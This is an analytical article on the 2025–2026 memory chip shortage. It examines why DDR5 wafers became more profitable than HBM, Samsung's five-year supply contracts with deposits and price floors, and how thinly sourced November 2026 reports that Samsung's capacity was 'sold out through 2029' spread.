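SK hynix said on its April 23, 2026 call that investment had slowed after the downturn and that a lack of space limited any short-term increase in production, Digital Today reported. TrendForce expected memory makers' 2026 output growth to come mostly from denser process generations, with only small gains in the number of wafers. According to TrendForce, the makers also switched some NAND lines to DRAM in early 2026, which suggests how short of DRAM capacity they were.

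Stockpiling is harder to measure, because an order for stock looks the same to a seller as an order for immediate use. TrendForce reported that cloud companies were expanding their DDR5 inventories in late 2025, and in July 2026 it expected them to build up more RDIMMs in the second half of the year. Phone makers had built up stocks too. They accepted almost any price in the first half of 2026, but by the third quarter they had high inventories and weak sales and were bargaining again, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. By contrast, even the largest PC makers, which had supply agreements, saw their stocks shrink in the first quarter. Stockpiling made the shortage worse, but it doesn't look like the original cause, and its effect could reverse once buyers start using their stocks.

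A simple model helps in weighing these causes. Suppose that buyers reduce the quantity they want by about 1% when the price rises by 10%. This is an illustrative figure, though memory buyers do respond slowly. If demand at the old price is g times the supply, the price has to rise by a factor of

price rise = g^10

before the two match. A fivefold price then needs a g of only 1.17, meaning that demand outran supply by 17%. The wafers that moved to HBM during 2025 cut conventional output by a little under 5%, which on its own would give a price rise of about 60%. The other causes would have to supply the rest.

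If the makers had never converted any lines to HBM, they could have made about 22% more conventional DRAM at the end of 2025, enough to close a 17% gap. But this comparison probably overstates HBM's role in the shortage. Without HBM orders, the makers might have left some of those wafers unused, as they did with conventional memory in the slump. Most likely, HBM used up the industry's slack over several years, and demand for server DRAM then turned a tight market into a severe shortage within a few months.

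### When a wafer of DDR5 became worth more

Higher prices changed which product a maker should want to produce. Suppose a wafer provides G gigabytes of DDR5. The same wafer provides G/r gigabytes of HBM, where r is the trade ratio, about three in 2026. If m_D and m_H are the profits on a gigabyte of DDR5 and of HBM, the wafer earns more as HBM only when

(G/r) × m_H > G × m_D

or

m_H > r × m_D

A gigabyte of HBM therefore has to earn more than three times as much as a gigabyte of DDR5. The condition can also be written in prices. Processing the wafer costs about the same either way, so that cost cancels out, and HBM wins when

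p_H − k > r × p_D

where p_H and p_D are the prices per gigabyte and k is the extra cost of the TSVs, stacking and testing for a gigabyte of HBM.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. HBM sells for $15 a gigabyte under an annual contract, so its price stays fixed while DDR5 doubles from $4 to $8.

| | DDR5 at $4 | HBM at $15 | DDR5 at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer cost per gigabyte | $1.50 | $4.50 | $1.50 |
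| Extra cost per gigabyte | – | $2.00 | – |
| Profit per gigabyte | $2.50 | $8.50 | $6.50 |
| Gigabytes per wafer | 1,800 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Profit per wafer | $4,500 | $5,100 | $11,700 |

At the old DDR5 price, the maker earns $600 more from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of DDR5. After the price doubles, it earns more than twice as much from the DDR5 wafer as from the HBM wafer, even though HBM is still more profitable per gigabyte. DDR5 becomes the more profitable use of a wafer once its price passes $4.33.

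Actual prices moved similarly. Wccftech reported that a 64GB RDIMM rose from about $265 in the third quarter of 2025 to $450 in the fourth, or from about $4.10 to $7 a gigabyte. According to TrendForce, HBM3E had previously cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. If that multiple applied in the third quarter, HBM3E at the same price would have cost only 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as DDR5 a quarter later, already below a trade ratio of three.

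TrendForce calculated from die sizes, yields and prices per gigabit that, starting in the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for 64GB RDIMMs brought in both more revenue and more profit than a wafer of HBM. Wccftech dates the reversal at Samsung slightly earlier, which is plausible because Samsung was reportedly accepting low prices on HBM to win market share. Chippong was still claiming in May 2026 that HBM brought in three to five times as much revenue per wafer as DDR5, but that was badly out of date by then.

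HBM fell behind because negotiations over its 2026 prices began before the shortage, when buyers still had more bargaining power. Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 purchases in May 2025, and the early prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025. TrendForce adds that a new supplier had entered the market, presumably Samsung with the HBM3E it had struggled to qualify. The makers renegotiated some contracts after DDR5 prices rose, and in December 2025 TrendForce expected HBM3E prices to increase slightly in 2026. In June 2026, however, it reported that HBM contract prices had declined that year and had held back SK hynix's average price.

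Samsung confirmed the reversal on its April call. It said conventional DRAM was "showing relatively higher profitability than HBM" and gave the same reason, that it negotiates HBM prices once a year and conventional prices every quarter, according to Digital Today. Estimates of the gap grew over the following months. The Korean business site Chosun Biz put it at more than 15 percentage points of operating margin for the first quarter, in an article translated in Awesome Capital's *Korean Article That Sent Memory Stocks Tumbling And Sparked A Global Selloff* (2026). By August, another Korean outlet, Bloter, put HBM about 40 points behind DDR5, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026).

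### Some capacity returns to DDR5

Memory makers kept producing HBM in early 2026 even though conventional DRAM earned more profit per wafer. Samsung said in April that a product mix heavily skewed toward conventional DRAM might hold back AI data center construction, and that it would keep a "balanced product mix". It argued that demand for the two is linked, since customers who install more AI servers also need more ordinary ones. It also cited long-term customer relationships and the need to stay competitive in HBM technology. Samsung expected the profitability gap to shrink a lot in 2027, when new HBM prices would apply, so it had little reason to give up HBM customers for one year of higher profit.

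There were still signs of a shift as early as December 2025, when TrendForce wrote that some suppliers were moving capacity toward DDR5. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* reported that Samsung would free about 80,000 wafers a month for conventional products by reducing HBM3E production and moving older lines to newer processes. Samsung's HBM production probably didn't fall by nearly that much, since the company said in April that it expected its HBM sales to more than triple in 2026.

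On June 23, Chosun Biz published the report that drew the most attention, writing that SK hynix was delaying the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 and would use the delay to sell more conventional DRAM. An unnamed person familiar with the company said its managers were conscious of how much Samsung was earning from conventional memory. Korean share prices fell by about 10% that day, according to Awesome Capital, and traders pointed to the article. Mujtaba repeated the story in *After Earning Major Profits From HBM*, and Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, still attributed it to South Korean reports a week later. The wide coverage therefore adds little independent evidence.

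Some of the article's figures also look wrong, including its claim that HBM made up over 40% of SK hynix's revenue. Bernstein's figures imply HBM revenue of about $6.8 billion in the second quarter. That is less than a quarter of the $28 billion TrendForce estimated for the company's DRAM revenue in the first quarter, when the total was smaller.

TrendForce gave the claim some support when it cut its estimate of SK hynix's 2026 HBM4 shipments from 4.5 to 4 billion gigabits (*Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy*, 2026). But the section heading in its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) mentions delays in qualification (the customer's tests of a new product) as well as capacity moving to DDR5 and LPDDR5. The person quoted by Chosun Biz gave a third reason, falling forecasts for Nvidia's Rubin processors. If SK hynix couldn't yet sell all the HBM4 it had planned to make, using the wafers for DDR5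 was an easy decision and tells us less about its priorities.

The quantity involved was small in any case. At a trade ratio of three, cutting half a billion gigabits of HBM4 would make room for 1.5 billion gigabits of DDR5. Based on its revenue and average price, the industry was shipping roughly 100 billion gigabits of DRAM a quarter, so this would add less than 1% to supply over half a year. At the same time, TrendForce raised its estimate for Samsung's HBM4 shipments from 3.5 to 4 billion gigabits, which cancelled out the cut at SK hynix.

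In July, both companies reportedly assigned uncommitted capacity to server DDR5, but they kept to the HBM volumes they had promised, according to Wang. PC and phone makers could expect little benefit, since the extra DDR5 was mostly for servers.

On July 29, SK hynix said it manages its products according to customers' needs and the supply situation rather than one quarter's profitability, and would increase HBM4 production in the second half (Kwon, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "고부가 제품 출하 하반기로 밀려…HBM4 판매 확대 기대*). It also said shipments of some high-value products had slipped from the second quarter into the second half, which fits the reports of qualification delays.

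Still, SK hynix had an incentive to make more DDR5. TrendForce reported that the company's average DRAM price rose about 30% in the second quarter, roughly half the increase forecast for conventional DRAM. Its operating profit reached a record 60.5 trillion won but was 4.1% below analysts' expectations. Some in the market thought the company's focus on HBM had kept it from benefiting fully from the shortage, according to *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회* (Park, 2026).

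Other reports from the same months suggested that Samsung would make more HBM. Samsung was directing much of P4, its newest plant at Pyeongtaek, to the DRAM used in HBM4, according to Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*. A new line there was to process 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month by the first quarter of 2027. The post is an AI-assisted summary of trade reports, so its numbers may be unreliable. The line will use Samsung's 1c process, which can also make DDR5, so Samsung could still change the mix of HBM and DDR5.

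These reports are compatible because the July shift involved spare capacity on existing lines in 2026, when HBM prices were fixed at a low level, whereas P4's new lines will mostly produce in 2027, under new prices. This fits TrendForce's forecast that HBM will take a larger share of wafers in 2027. On July 22, one day after Wang's article, TrendForce wrote that HBM and SOCAMM, a small module of LPDDR for AI servers, were taking up more wafers and would tighten the supply of RDIMMs in 2027. The return to DDR5 was therefore partial, and the makers probably saw it as temporary.

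### What expensive DDR5 did to HBM prices

Once a wafer of DDR5 earned more than a wafer of HBM, the makers could threaten to switch production to DDR5 unless Nvidia and other HBM customers paid more. The threat was believable because lines converted to HBM can still produce DDR5, although switching would leave expensive stacking and TSV equipment idle. The makers had already promised their HBM volumes for 2026, so the threat applied mainly to the 2027 contracts, which the two sides began negotiating in the second quarter of 2026.

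Under the price condition above, a maker should prefer HBM only if its price is at least r × p_D + k. In the illustrative example, with DDR5 at $8, a trade ratio of three and an extra cost of $2, this minimum is $26 a gigabyte, 73% more than the old contract price of $15. If the next generation of HBM has a ratio of four, the minimum rises to $34. Each further $1 increase in the DDR5 price raises the minimum that HBM customers have to pay by $3 at a ratio of three, or $4 at a ratio of four.

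TrendForce predicted in June that the makers would divide their capacity between HBM and conventional DRAM based on the outcome of these talks, and that HBM contract prices could rise severalfold in 2027. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) also described the surge in DDR5 prices as giving the makers leverage to raise HBM4 prices. So even SK hynix, which gained less directly from expensive DDR5, stood to gain through its HBM contracts.

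August forecasts for HBM prices were lower than TrendForce's in June but still steep. TrendForce reported that analysts cited by Bloter expected contract prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and that the bank UBS expected the average price to rise by about 79%. Nvidia seemed able to pay. It was reportedly planning to raise its server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, and Fubon Research estimated that it could keep a gross margin of 75–80% even if the HBM4 in its Rubin systems cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. Higher server prices would pass the cost on to Nvidia's cloud customers, which are also the largest buyers of server DDR5.

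Nvidia also tried to get more use out of the HBM it could buy. In late August it reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of HBM4 in stacks of eight dies rather than twelve (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Twenty-four dies make two 12-die stacks or three 8-die stacks, so if a Rubin processor needs eight stacks in either case, Nvidia can equip 50% more processors from the same dies. Internet Info Agency's *NVIDIA Adjusts HBM4 Strategy* (2026) gives this as the aim, along with less heat and better yields.

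If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, shorter stacks would give the maker about 63% more working stacks from the same number of dies, rather than the 50% more it would get if no layers failed. With 3-gigabyte dies, each processor would have 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288, a third less. Its memory bandwidth need not fall, because a shorter stack has just as many data lines. But operators would have to spread large models across more processors, and each processor would have less room for the data it keeps for individual users.

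Nvidia was considering similar choices for Rubin Ultra, the processor it plans for 2027. It had intended to use 12-die stacks of HBM4E, but by the third quarter it was also considering 8-die HBM4E and 8- and 12-die HBM4, according to TrendForce analysis relayed in the Korean press. DRAM supply was tight through 2027, and there were doubts about how soon the makers could qualify the taller HBM4E stacks and produce them with good yields. Shorter stacks would let the makers supply more processors without using more wafers, but wafers would return to DDR5 only if Nvidia also bought fewer dies in total.

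## July to October 2026: Multi-year contracts take up Samsung's output for 2027

While the memory makers were negotiating HBM prices for 2027, Samsung was changing how it sold conventional memory. In early 2026 it had avoided promising quantities to particular customers because prices were rising fast. By late July it had signed five-year contracts with five of the largest buyers and planned to sell most of its DRAM and NAND under similar contracts.

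### The terms of the contracts

Samsung described the contracts on its July 30 earnings call. Its results release from the same day (Samsung, 2026) mentions supply constraints but not the contracts, so the terms given here come from reports on the call.

The basic term is five years, which the two sides then extend on a rolling basis, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*. A second report on the call, 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약[컨콜종합]*, adds that they extend it by one year every year. For example, after the first year of a contract covering 2027 to 2031, the parties would add 2032, and the customer would again have five years of supply ahead of it. A customer that expects a slump can stop extending, but the remaining four years still bind both sides. The extensions seem to need a new agreement each time, since Samsung was still negotiating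 some of them in October.

Samsung said many of the contracts also include deposit-like prepayments, and that it had already received about a quarter of these prepayments. The second report instead describes a prepayment of about 25% of the contracted volume, which would be a far larger sum. Samsung's chip division had revenue of 127.5 trillion won in the second quarter. If five-year contracts covered only a tenth of sales at that rate, they would be worth about 255 trillion won, and a 25% prepayment would be about 64 trillion.

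Samsung's accounts don't contain nearly that much. Its contract liabilities, meaning money received for goods not yet delivered, were 23.6 trillion won for the whole company at the end of June, according to *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'* (박, 2026). Some deposits may have arrived in July, but the first reading fits much better. 박 also reports that Samsung had received a quarter of the scheduled deposits, not a quarter of the contracts' value.

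The same accounts allow a rough estimate of the deposits. Contract liabilities rose by 8.5 trillion won between March and June, and 박 presumes that the memory contracts caused the rise. If the whole rise came from deposits, and customers had paid a quarter of the deposits they had agreed to, total deposits would be about 34 trillion won, or $25 billion. That is less than a month of the chip division's revenue. If the contracts covered a third of the division's sales for five years, the deposits would be about 4% of the contracts' value.

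Samsung also set a minimum price for conventional products, which it said was high enough to reflect the risk of its future investment, but it didn't disclose the level. Markos points out in *Samsung earnings call*, an investor's notes on the call, that "a floor can exist and still sit low". The accounts of the call don't mention a maximum price. Some of Samsung's contracts probably have one, because TrendForce estimates that price caps cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, but that estimate is for the whole industry. Samsung declined to give the size of the deposits, citing confidentiality agreements.

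### What each side gains and risks

If a contract has both a floor F and a ceiling C, and otherwise follows the market price p, the customer pays

contract price = min(C, max(F, p))

The table shows the effect with an invented floor of $8 a gigabyte and an invented ceiling of $18. The price in the middle row is close to the industry average for the third quarter of 2026.

| Market price | Contract price | Effect on the customer |
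|---|---|---|
| $24 | $18 | saves $6 |
| $15 | $15 | none |
| $4 | $8 | pays $4 extra |

Without a ceiling, the customer in the first row pays the full $24 and gains only the certainty of delivery.

The floor protects Samsung against part of a slump. If the market price fell from $15 to $4 and Samsung had no contracts, its revenue per gigabyte would fall by 73%. With 65% of its output under contract at the $8 floor, the average would be $6.60, a fall of 56%. That is still a severe slump, so Markos probably goes too far in arguing that such contracts are "removing the crash" from the memory business.

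A guaranteed minimum price was worth less to Samsung at the start of the year, when it could expect to sell the same chip for much more a few months later. By July price increases had slowed, and the guarantee had become more attractive. Samsung may also have been thinking of Chinese competition. *삼성, 메모리 '5년 계약' 시대 연다…CXMT 추격에 고객부터 선점* (조, 2026) describes the contracts as a way to secure customers before CXMT catches up. The contracts also help Samsung decide what to build, and *삼성전자, 메모리 '수주산업'으로 바꾼다…'70% 장기계약'으로* (이, 2026) reports that the company has begun to plan its investment around signed contracts instead of demand forecasts.

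The customers' main gain is supply. A cloud company that can't get memory may have to leave a finished data center partly empty, which probably costs it more than overpaying for DRAM. Refusing to sign was also risky. Samsung said in July that almost every customer wanted a long-term contract and that it lacked the capacity to serve them all. According to Markos, Samsung was giving capacity to customers that committed to buying and accepted terms binding on both sides, while the others waited. AI developers were also asking Samsung directly for multi-year supply, because they couldn't get enough computing capacity from the cloud companies.

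Earlier long-term agreements in the industry usually set a target quantity and left the price open. When demand fell, customers ordered less and rarely paid a penalty, so the agreements did little to stop the swings in prices and profits. Samsung's new contracts differ in having deposits, price floors and an obligation to buy. But a customer could still decide that breaking the contract is cheaper than keeping it. That happens when

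(F − p) × Q > D + L

where Q is the quantity it still has to buy, D is the deposit it would lose, and L covers everything else, including damages and the risk of getting no memory in the next shortage.

Suppose a customer agreed to buy 100 million gigabytes a year for five years. At $15 a gigabyte, the contract would be worth $7.5 billion, and a 4% deposit would be $300 million. If the market price fell to $4 after two years and the contract's floor price were $8, the customer would pay $1.2 billion more than the market price over the remaining three years, four times its deposit. If it stood to lose only the deposit, it would gain by leaving once the market price dropped below $7. The deposits therefore look too small to keep a customer in its contract through a deep slump, unless Samsung is willing to enforce the contract in court or the customer fears losing its place in the queue. If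 the real deposits are larger than this estimate, or the floors lower, customers have less reason to leave.

Samsung would have to weigh enforcing the contracts against keeping future business, since its largest customers in a slump would also be its largest customers in the recovery. 이데일리's *수익 안정성 높이는 메모리칩 5년 계약…AI수요 꺾일 땐 변수로[이슈포커스]* (2026) raises similar doubts, treating weaker AI demand as the main threat to the five-year contracts, though it agrees that they make earnings steadier.

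SK hynix has used somewhat different terms, emphasizing prices that follow the market, while Samsung has emphasized prepayment (이, 2026, *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*). Customers have less reason to break a contract if its price falls with the market, but the maker bears more of the loss when prices drop. By December, investors had begun to take an interest in this difference because some forecasters expected DRAM prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027 and to fall in 2028.

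Long contracts also make the rest of the market less stable. If contracted customers take a fixed 65% of output and total demand falls by 10%, the whole reduction comes from the other 35%, where sales fall by 29%. If demand rises instead, buyers without contracts have to compete for that small remainder.

### From five customers to ten

Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory business, called the first five customers the "five major global data center clients". Fortune (2026) suggested that he might mean Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. Samsung hasn't confirmed the names, but its quarterly filing in November lists Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, among its five largest customers, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). The filing also confirms that Samsung has multi-year memory contracts with several global customers through overseas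 subsidiaries.

In July, Samsung was in the final stage of talks with five more customers, all in AI. Wang (2026) noted in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that the contracts reserved NAND as well as DRAM.

DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, published Han's article five days after the call. Han wrote that memory makers had finished much of their allocation talks for 2027, which was unusually early for conventional DRAM. Samsung's statements make that claim believable, but they don't support the headline's "sold out", because Samsung was still negotiating with five of the ten customers it had counted.

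By October 29 Samsung had signed multi-year contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with another ten, with some of those talks almost finished. The ten signed contracts presumably include the five that were close to completion in July. Until then the customers had mostly been cloud companies, server makers and AI processor designers, but demand for long-term contracts was now spreading to phone, car and network equipment companies, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. Samsung was describing requests for contracts, so its remarks don't show that any phone or car maker had signed one.

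Some existing customers had also nearly agreed to extend their contracts, and had requested extensions well beyond what Samsung had expected, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*. Others asked for larger quantities for the years their contracts already covered. Samsung said it was studying whether it could produce more but had little room to increase output at the time.

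It is harder to tell how much of the 2027 output these contracts covered. In July Samsung said that once it finished its talks with the five AI customers, contracts would cover 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity. In October, with ten customers signed, it said that covering 60–70% of its 2030 capacity was a goal coming within reach. These statements don't quite match, so either the ten contracts covered less than Samsung had expected in July, or Samsung had already been referring to 2030 capacity then.

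The base year makes a large difference. If capacity grows by 30% between 2027 and 2030, a fixed quantity equal to 65% of the 2030 output would be about 85% of the 2027 output. But if contracted quantities rise each year as new fabs open, the share in 2027 could be well below 65%. Samsung hasn't published a schedule. The target is easy to confuse with the 60–70% figure in the November reports, which was the share of customers' demand that Samsung could meet.

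### How KB Securities arrived at 80%

The best-known figure for 2027 is KB Securities' October estimate that customers had booked 80% of Samsung's planned memory output. Kim Dong-won, the broker's head of research, said that hyperscalers were competing for the rest. If x is HBM's share of total output, KB's figures of 70% for conventional memory and 100% for HBM require

0.7 × (1 − x) + x = 0.8

which gives x = 1/3. HBM is nowhere near a third of the memory Samsung makes if the unit is gigabytes. EconoTimes, which took the estimate from The Korea Herald, doesn't give a unit, but it is possible to test several.

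| Unit | HBM's share | Total booked |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM bits, 2027 | 13% | 74% |
| Memory revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 8% | 72% |
| Memory revenue, 2027 | 20–24% | 76–77% |
| DRAM wafers, 2027 | 37% | 81% |

The share of bits is TrendForce's forecast for the industry. Including NAND, which makers ship in far larger quantities, would reduce HBM's share to almost nothing and the total to about 70%. The revenue share for 2026 comes from Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM sales. The 2027 figure is based on three assumptions: Samsung raises its HBM output from 180,000 to 250,000 wafers a month, as Korean industry estimates suggest; the average HBM price rises by the 100–150% KB forecasts; and Samsung's other memory revenue stays at its third-quarter level. The wafer share is 250,000 HBM wafers a month divided by roughly 680,000 DRAM wafers. The DRAM figure is Samsung's 38% share of DRAM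 revenue multiplied by an industry wafer total implied by TrendForce's 2024 figures.

KB's percentages are most consistent with shares of DRAM wafers, although its estimate is supposed to include NAND. They could also be shares of revenue at 2027 prices. If KB rounded both percentages to the nearest five points, HBM's share could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. Even with generous rounding, the percentages are not consistent with shares of bits.

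The 70% figure is more useful for buyers of ordinary memory, because HBM accounts for the entire difference between it and the higher total. However, the 70% may not be an independent count. It equals the top of Samsung's announced target range, and KB could have arrived at it by assuming that Samsung had already reached that level.

### What Samsung said on October 29

On its third-quarter call, Samsung repeated that its 2027 HBM was sold out. It added that the agreed prices had met a target that reflected its products' competitiveness, and that major customers were still asking for more HBM, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Samsung didn't give the prices, and because it set the target itself, meeting it doesn't show how much they rose. KB's forecast of 100–150% is higher than UBS's August forecast of 79%, partly because KB expects the more expensive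 HBM4 to provide 80% of Samsung's HBM revenue.

Samsung had sold out of HBM a year ahead before. On October 30, 2025, it told investors that customers had already reserved the HBM it planned to make in 2026 and that more orders were coming in, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics*. In 2026, customers also began committing to conventional memory years in advance.

The contracts for conventional memory also limit how much of the extra demand for HBM Samsung can meet. Any further wafers for HBM have to come from new capacity or from capacity for DRAM it hasn't promised to anyone. If KB's 70% figure applies to conventional DRAM, only 30% of that output was still uncommitted in October, and at a trade ratio of three, each additional gigabyte of HBM would displace three gigabytes of this uncommitted DRAM. Most of the buyers who depend on it don't have long contracts.

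Samsung's average DRAM price rose by 20% from the previous quarter and its average NAND price by nearly 10%, according to a Chinese transcript of the call, 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026). Prices rose for every type of use, with servers contributing most. The DRAM increase was much smaller than the second quarter's, which Markos put at around 45%, but slightly above the 13–18% that TrendForce had forecast for conventional contract prices across the industry. DRAM and NAND shipments each grew by only a low to mid single-digit percentage, so most of the revenue growth again came from higher prices.

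Samsung expected shipments to grow faster in the fourth quarter, with DRAM up 15–20% and NAND up about 15%. That is a large increase for a business whose memory lines had run at 100% of their available time from January to September. Some of it could come from new lines and denser chips, and some from stock. Samsung planned to give HBM, server DRAM and SSDs a larger share of its sales, so PC and phone makers might get little of the added supply. It also expected demand for phone and PC memory to weaken in 2027.

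The chip division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) on revenue of 147.1 trillion won ($110 billion). Its margin rose to 72% from 70% in the second quarter, and it provided nearly all of the group's profit of 107.4 trillion won. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) also reports Samsung's forecast that AI-driven demand would far exceed the industry's supply in 2027. These results help explain why customers accepted price floors and deposits, since Samsung's margins were high enough for it to do without almost any single customer that refused.

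### SK hynix and Micron

SK hynix said in July that it had completed long-term arrangements with about ten major customers. Like Samsung's, its contracts run for five years and include deposits, according to Markos, but the company wouldn't say what share of its output they covered. SK hynix had signed twice as many customers as Samsung had that month, so it may have been further along, though the number of customers is a poor guide to the quantities under contract.

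On September 30, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that buyers had committed to more than 75% of the company's planned production for 2027 and that customers were already discussing allocations for later years. That share is close to KB's figure of 80% for Samsung, and it is better evidence because it comes from the company itself. But some of the commitments Mehrotra described may be looser than a five-year contract with a deposit.

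## November 2026: The reports that Samsung's 2027 DRAM was effectively sold out

On November 21, 2026, the Korean outlet Economy Tribune reported that contracts already covered most of Samsung's memory capacity for 2027 to 2029. It cited unnamed industry sources, according to an English account of the report, *Samsung's Memory Is Almost Fully Booked Through 2029 as AI Buyers Lock* (Faisal, 2026). The sources also said that conventional DRAM wafer capacity for 2027 was effectively exhausted, some customers wanted contracts running into 2031, and the leading memory makers could meet only 60–70% of demand.

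Three weeks earlier, on its October 29 call, Samsung had said it had signed ten multi-year contracts and sold out a year's supply of HBM. It did not say its conventional DRAM was sold out.

### How the story spread

English-language sites picked up the story the same day. One Percent Lows relied on two of them, Wccftech and Digital Citizen, and noted that the reports gave no customer names, exact quantities or complete financial terms. On November 23, *RAM-Krise*, Hüber's article for the German site ComputerBase, credited Economy Tribune and separated Samsung's own statements from what it called rumours.

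The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) followed on November 24 with *三星2027至2029年存储产能据悉大部分已被锁定 部分客户寻求将长约延至2031年* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter but took their claims from an unnamed media report of November 21. The finance portals 中金在线 and 东方财富网 reprinted the article, so a search finds several pages with the same text. About five hours later a second Cailian item, 东方财富网's *三星2027至2029年存储产能已近售罄 算力基建对存储需求有望延续* (2026), repeated the claims and listed Chinese memory companies for investors. Giannotti's *Corrida da IA esgota fábricas de memória da Samsung até 2029* (2026) covered the story in Brazil that afternoon, and Shaik's *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (2026) covered it on November 26.

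No report from November 24 is known to have an independent source. The evidence for the story is one article and the people its reporter spoke to, regardless of how many sites carried it.

Later reports also made the claim stronger. Economy Tribune's sources said that "most" of the 2027–2029 capacity was under contract, which could mean 55% or 95%. Faisal and 财联社 both open by calling the capacity nearly sold out and give the weaker wording further down. Giannotti's headline says the AI race is exhausting Samsung's memory factories until 2029, and Shaik's headline omits the word "most". Accounts of conventional DRAM in 2027 also differ. Hüber calls the wafer capacity largely exhausted, One Percent Lows calls it nearly exhausted, and 财联社 calls it entirely sold out in practice.

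It is unclear whose conventional DRAM the sources meant. Faisal and Hüber mention it directly after Samsung's HBM, which suggests the sources meant Samsung's. 财联社 mentions it after a sentence about the main memory makers and includes a forecast that DRAM bit supply will grow by at most 20–25% a year, which reads like an estimate for the whole industry.

### What each claim rests on

| Claim | Who said it | Standing |
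|---|---|---|
| Samsung's HBM for 2027 is sold out | Samsung, in July and October | Confirmed |
| Conventional DRAM wafer capacity for 2027 is effectively exhausted | Unnamed industry sources | Unconfirmed |
| Most of Samsung's memory capacity for 2027–2029 is under contract | Unnamed industry sources | Unconfirmed, but close to Samsung's stated plans |
| Some customers want terms to 2031 | Unnamed industry sources | Unconfirmed, though Samsung has described requests for extensions |
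| The main makers can meet 60–70% of demand | Unnamed industry data | Unconfirmed |

The claim about 2027–2029, which made most of the headlines, adds little to what Samsung had already said. In July, Samsung said that filling 60–70% of planned capacity with multi-year contracts was "fully achievable", according to Money Today (2026). A five-year contract that starts in 2026 or 2027 covers 2027 through 2029. If Samsung had come near its target by November, "most" of its capacity for those years was under contract, and the unnamed sources were describing the same plan from the customers' side. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung locks up to 70% of memory chip supply for long-term agreements*, had reported much the same on August 31, with contracts running through 2031.

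The year 2031 is also unsurprising, because the first of Samsung's yearly extensions would take a five-year contract for 2026 to 2030 into 2031. Samsung gave no end dates for the long extensions that customers were requesting in October.

The phrase "sold out through 2029" was already circulating because of SK hynix. On its October 28 call, SK hynix said that its DRAM and HBM capacity was effectively sold out to 2029 if it counted agreements still under negotiation, 财联社 reported. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026), published on November 1, applied "Sold Out Until 2029" to both Samsung and SK hynix in its headline, but the article makes that claim only for SK hynix. Some of the later talk about Samsung may have come from this kind of confusion, though Economy Tribune did cite sources who spoke about Samsung.

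Reports that 2027 supply had sold out, or soon would, had also appeared several times before. In March, a KB Securities analyst forecast that Samsung might sell its entire memory output through 2027 (SamMobile, 2026). On August 4, DigiTimes reported that the memory makers had completed much of their allocation talks. By the next day, iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026) stated that the world's DRAM and HBM production for 2027 had already sold out. Samsung was still negotiating with customers in October, though those talks may only have turned existing allocations into longer contracts.

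### Whether 70% under contract can also be sold out

The unnamed sources' claim that Samsung had almost no conventional DRAM left to sell for 2027 matters most to buyers of ordinary memory. It at first seems to conflict with KB Securities' estimate a month earlier, in October, that five-year agreements covered only 70% of Samsung's conventional memory for 2027.

Both can be right if Samsung has promised most of the remaining 30% in other ways. If L is the share of output under long-term agreements and s is the share of the rest that Samsung has promised on shorter terms, then

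share promised = L + s × (1 − L)

With L at 70%, Samsung would have to promise about 83% of the remaining 30% to reach 95%, a level most people would call effectively sold out.

That is plausible, because Samsung has normally sold memory on shorter terms. Its agreements had typically covered a quarter or a year when co-chief executive Jun Young-hyun said in March 2026 that the company was considering three to five years, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant Shifts Strategy* (2026). A quarterly contract signed in November can't use up the following year's supply, but annual contracts can, and so can an understanding that regular customers will get their usual quantities at prices negotiated each quarter. Samsung also has to supply its own phone division. A buyer without an established relationship might therefore find nothing for sale even though Samsung had signed binding contracts for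 only 70% of its output.

The Korea Daily reported that SK hynix's long-term agreements covered more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028, but the same article described its DRAM and HBM as "practically" sold out. Deals under negotiation account for the difference. If Samsung's industry contacts also counted deals under negotiation, its talks with ten further customers would cover the remaining 30% if those customers took an average of 3% of output each.

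Samsung probably doesn't intend to sell all of its 2027 DRAM under multi-year contracts, since its target for them is only 60–70% of capacity. In October, Han (2026) described a similar level for memory makers in general in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. The November claim, if true, therefore probably also depends on annual deals and allocations.

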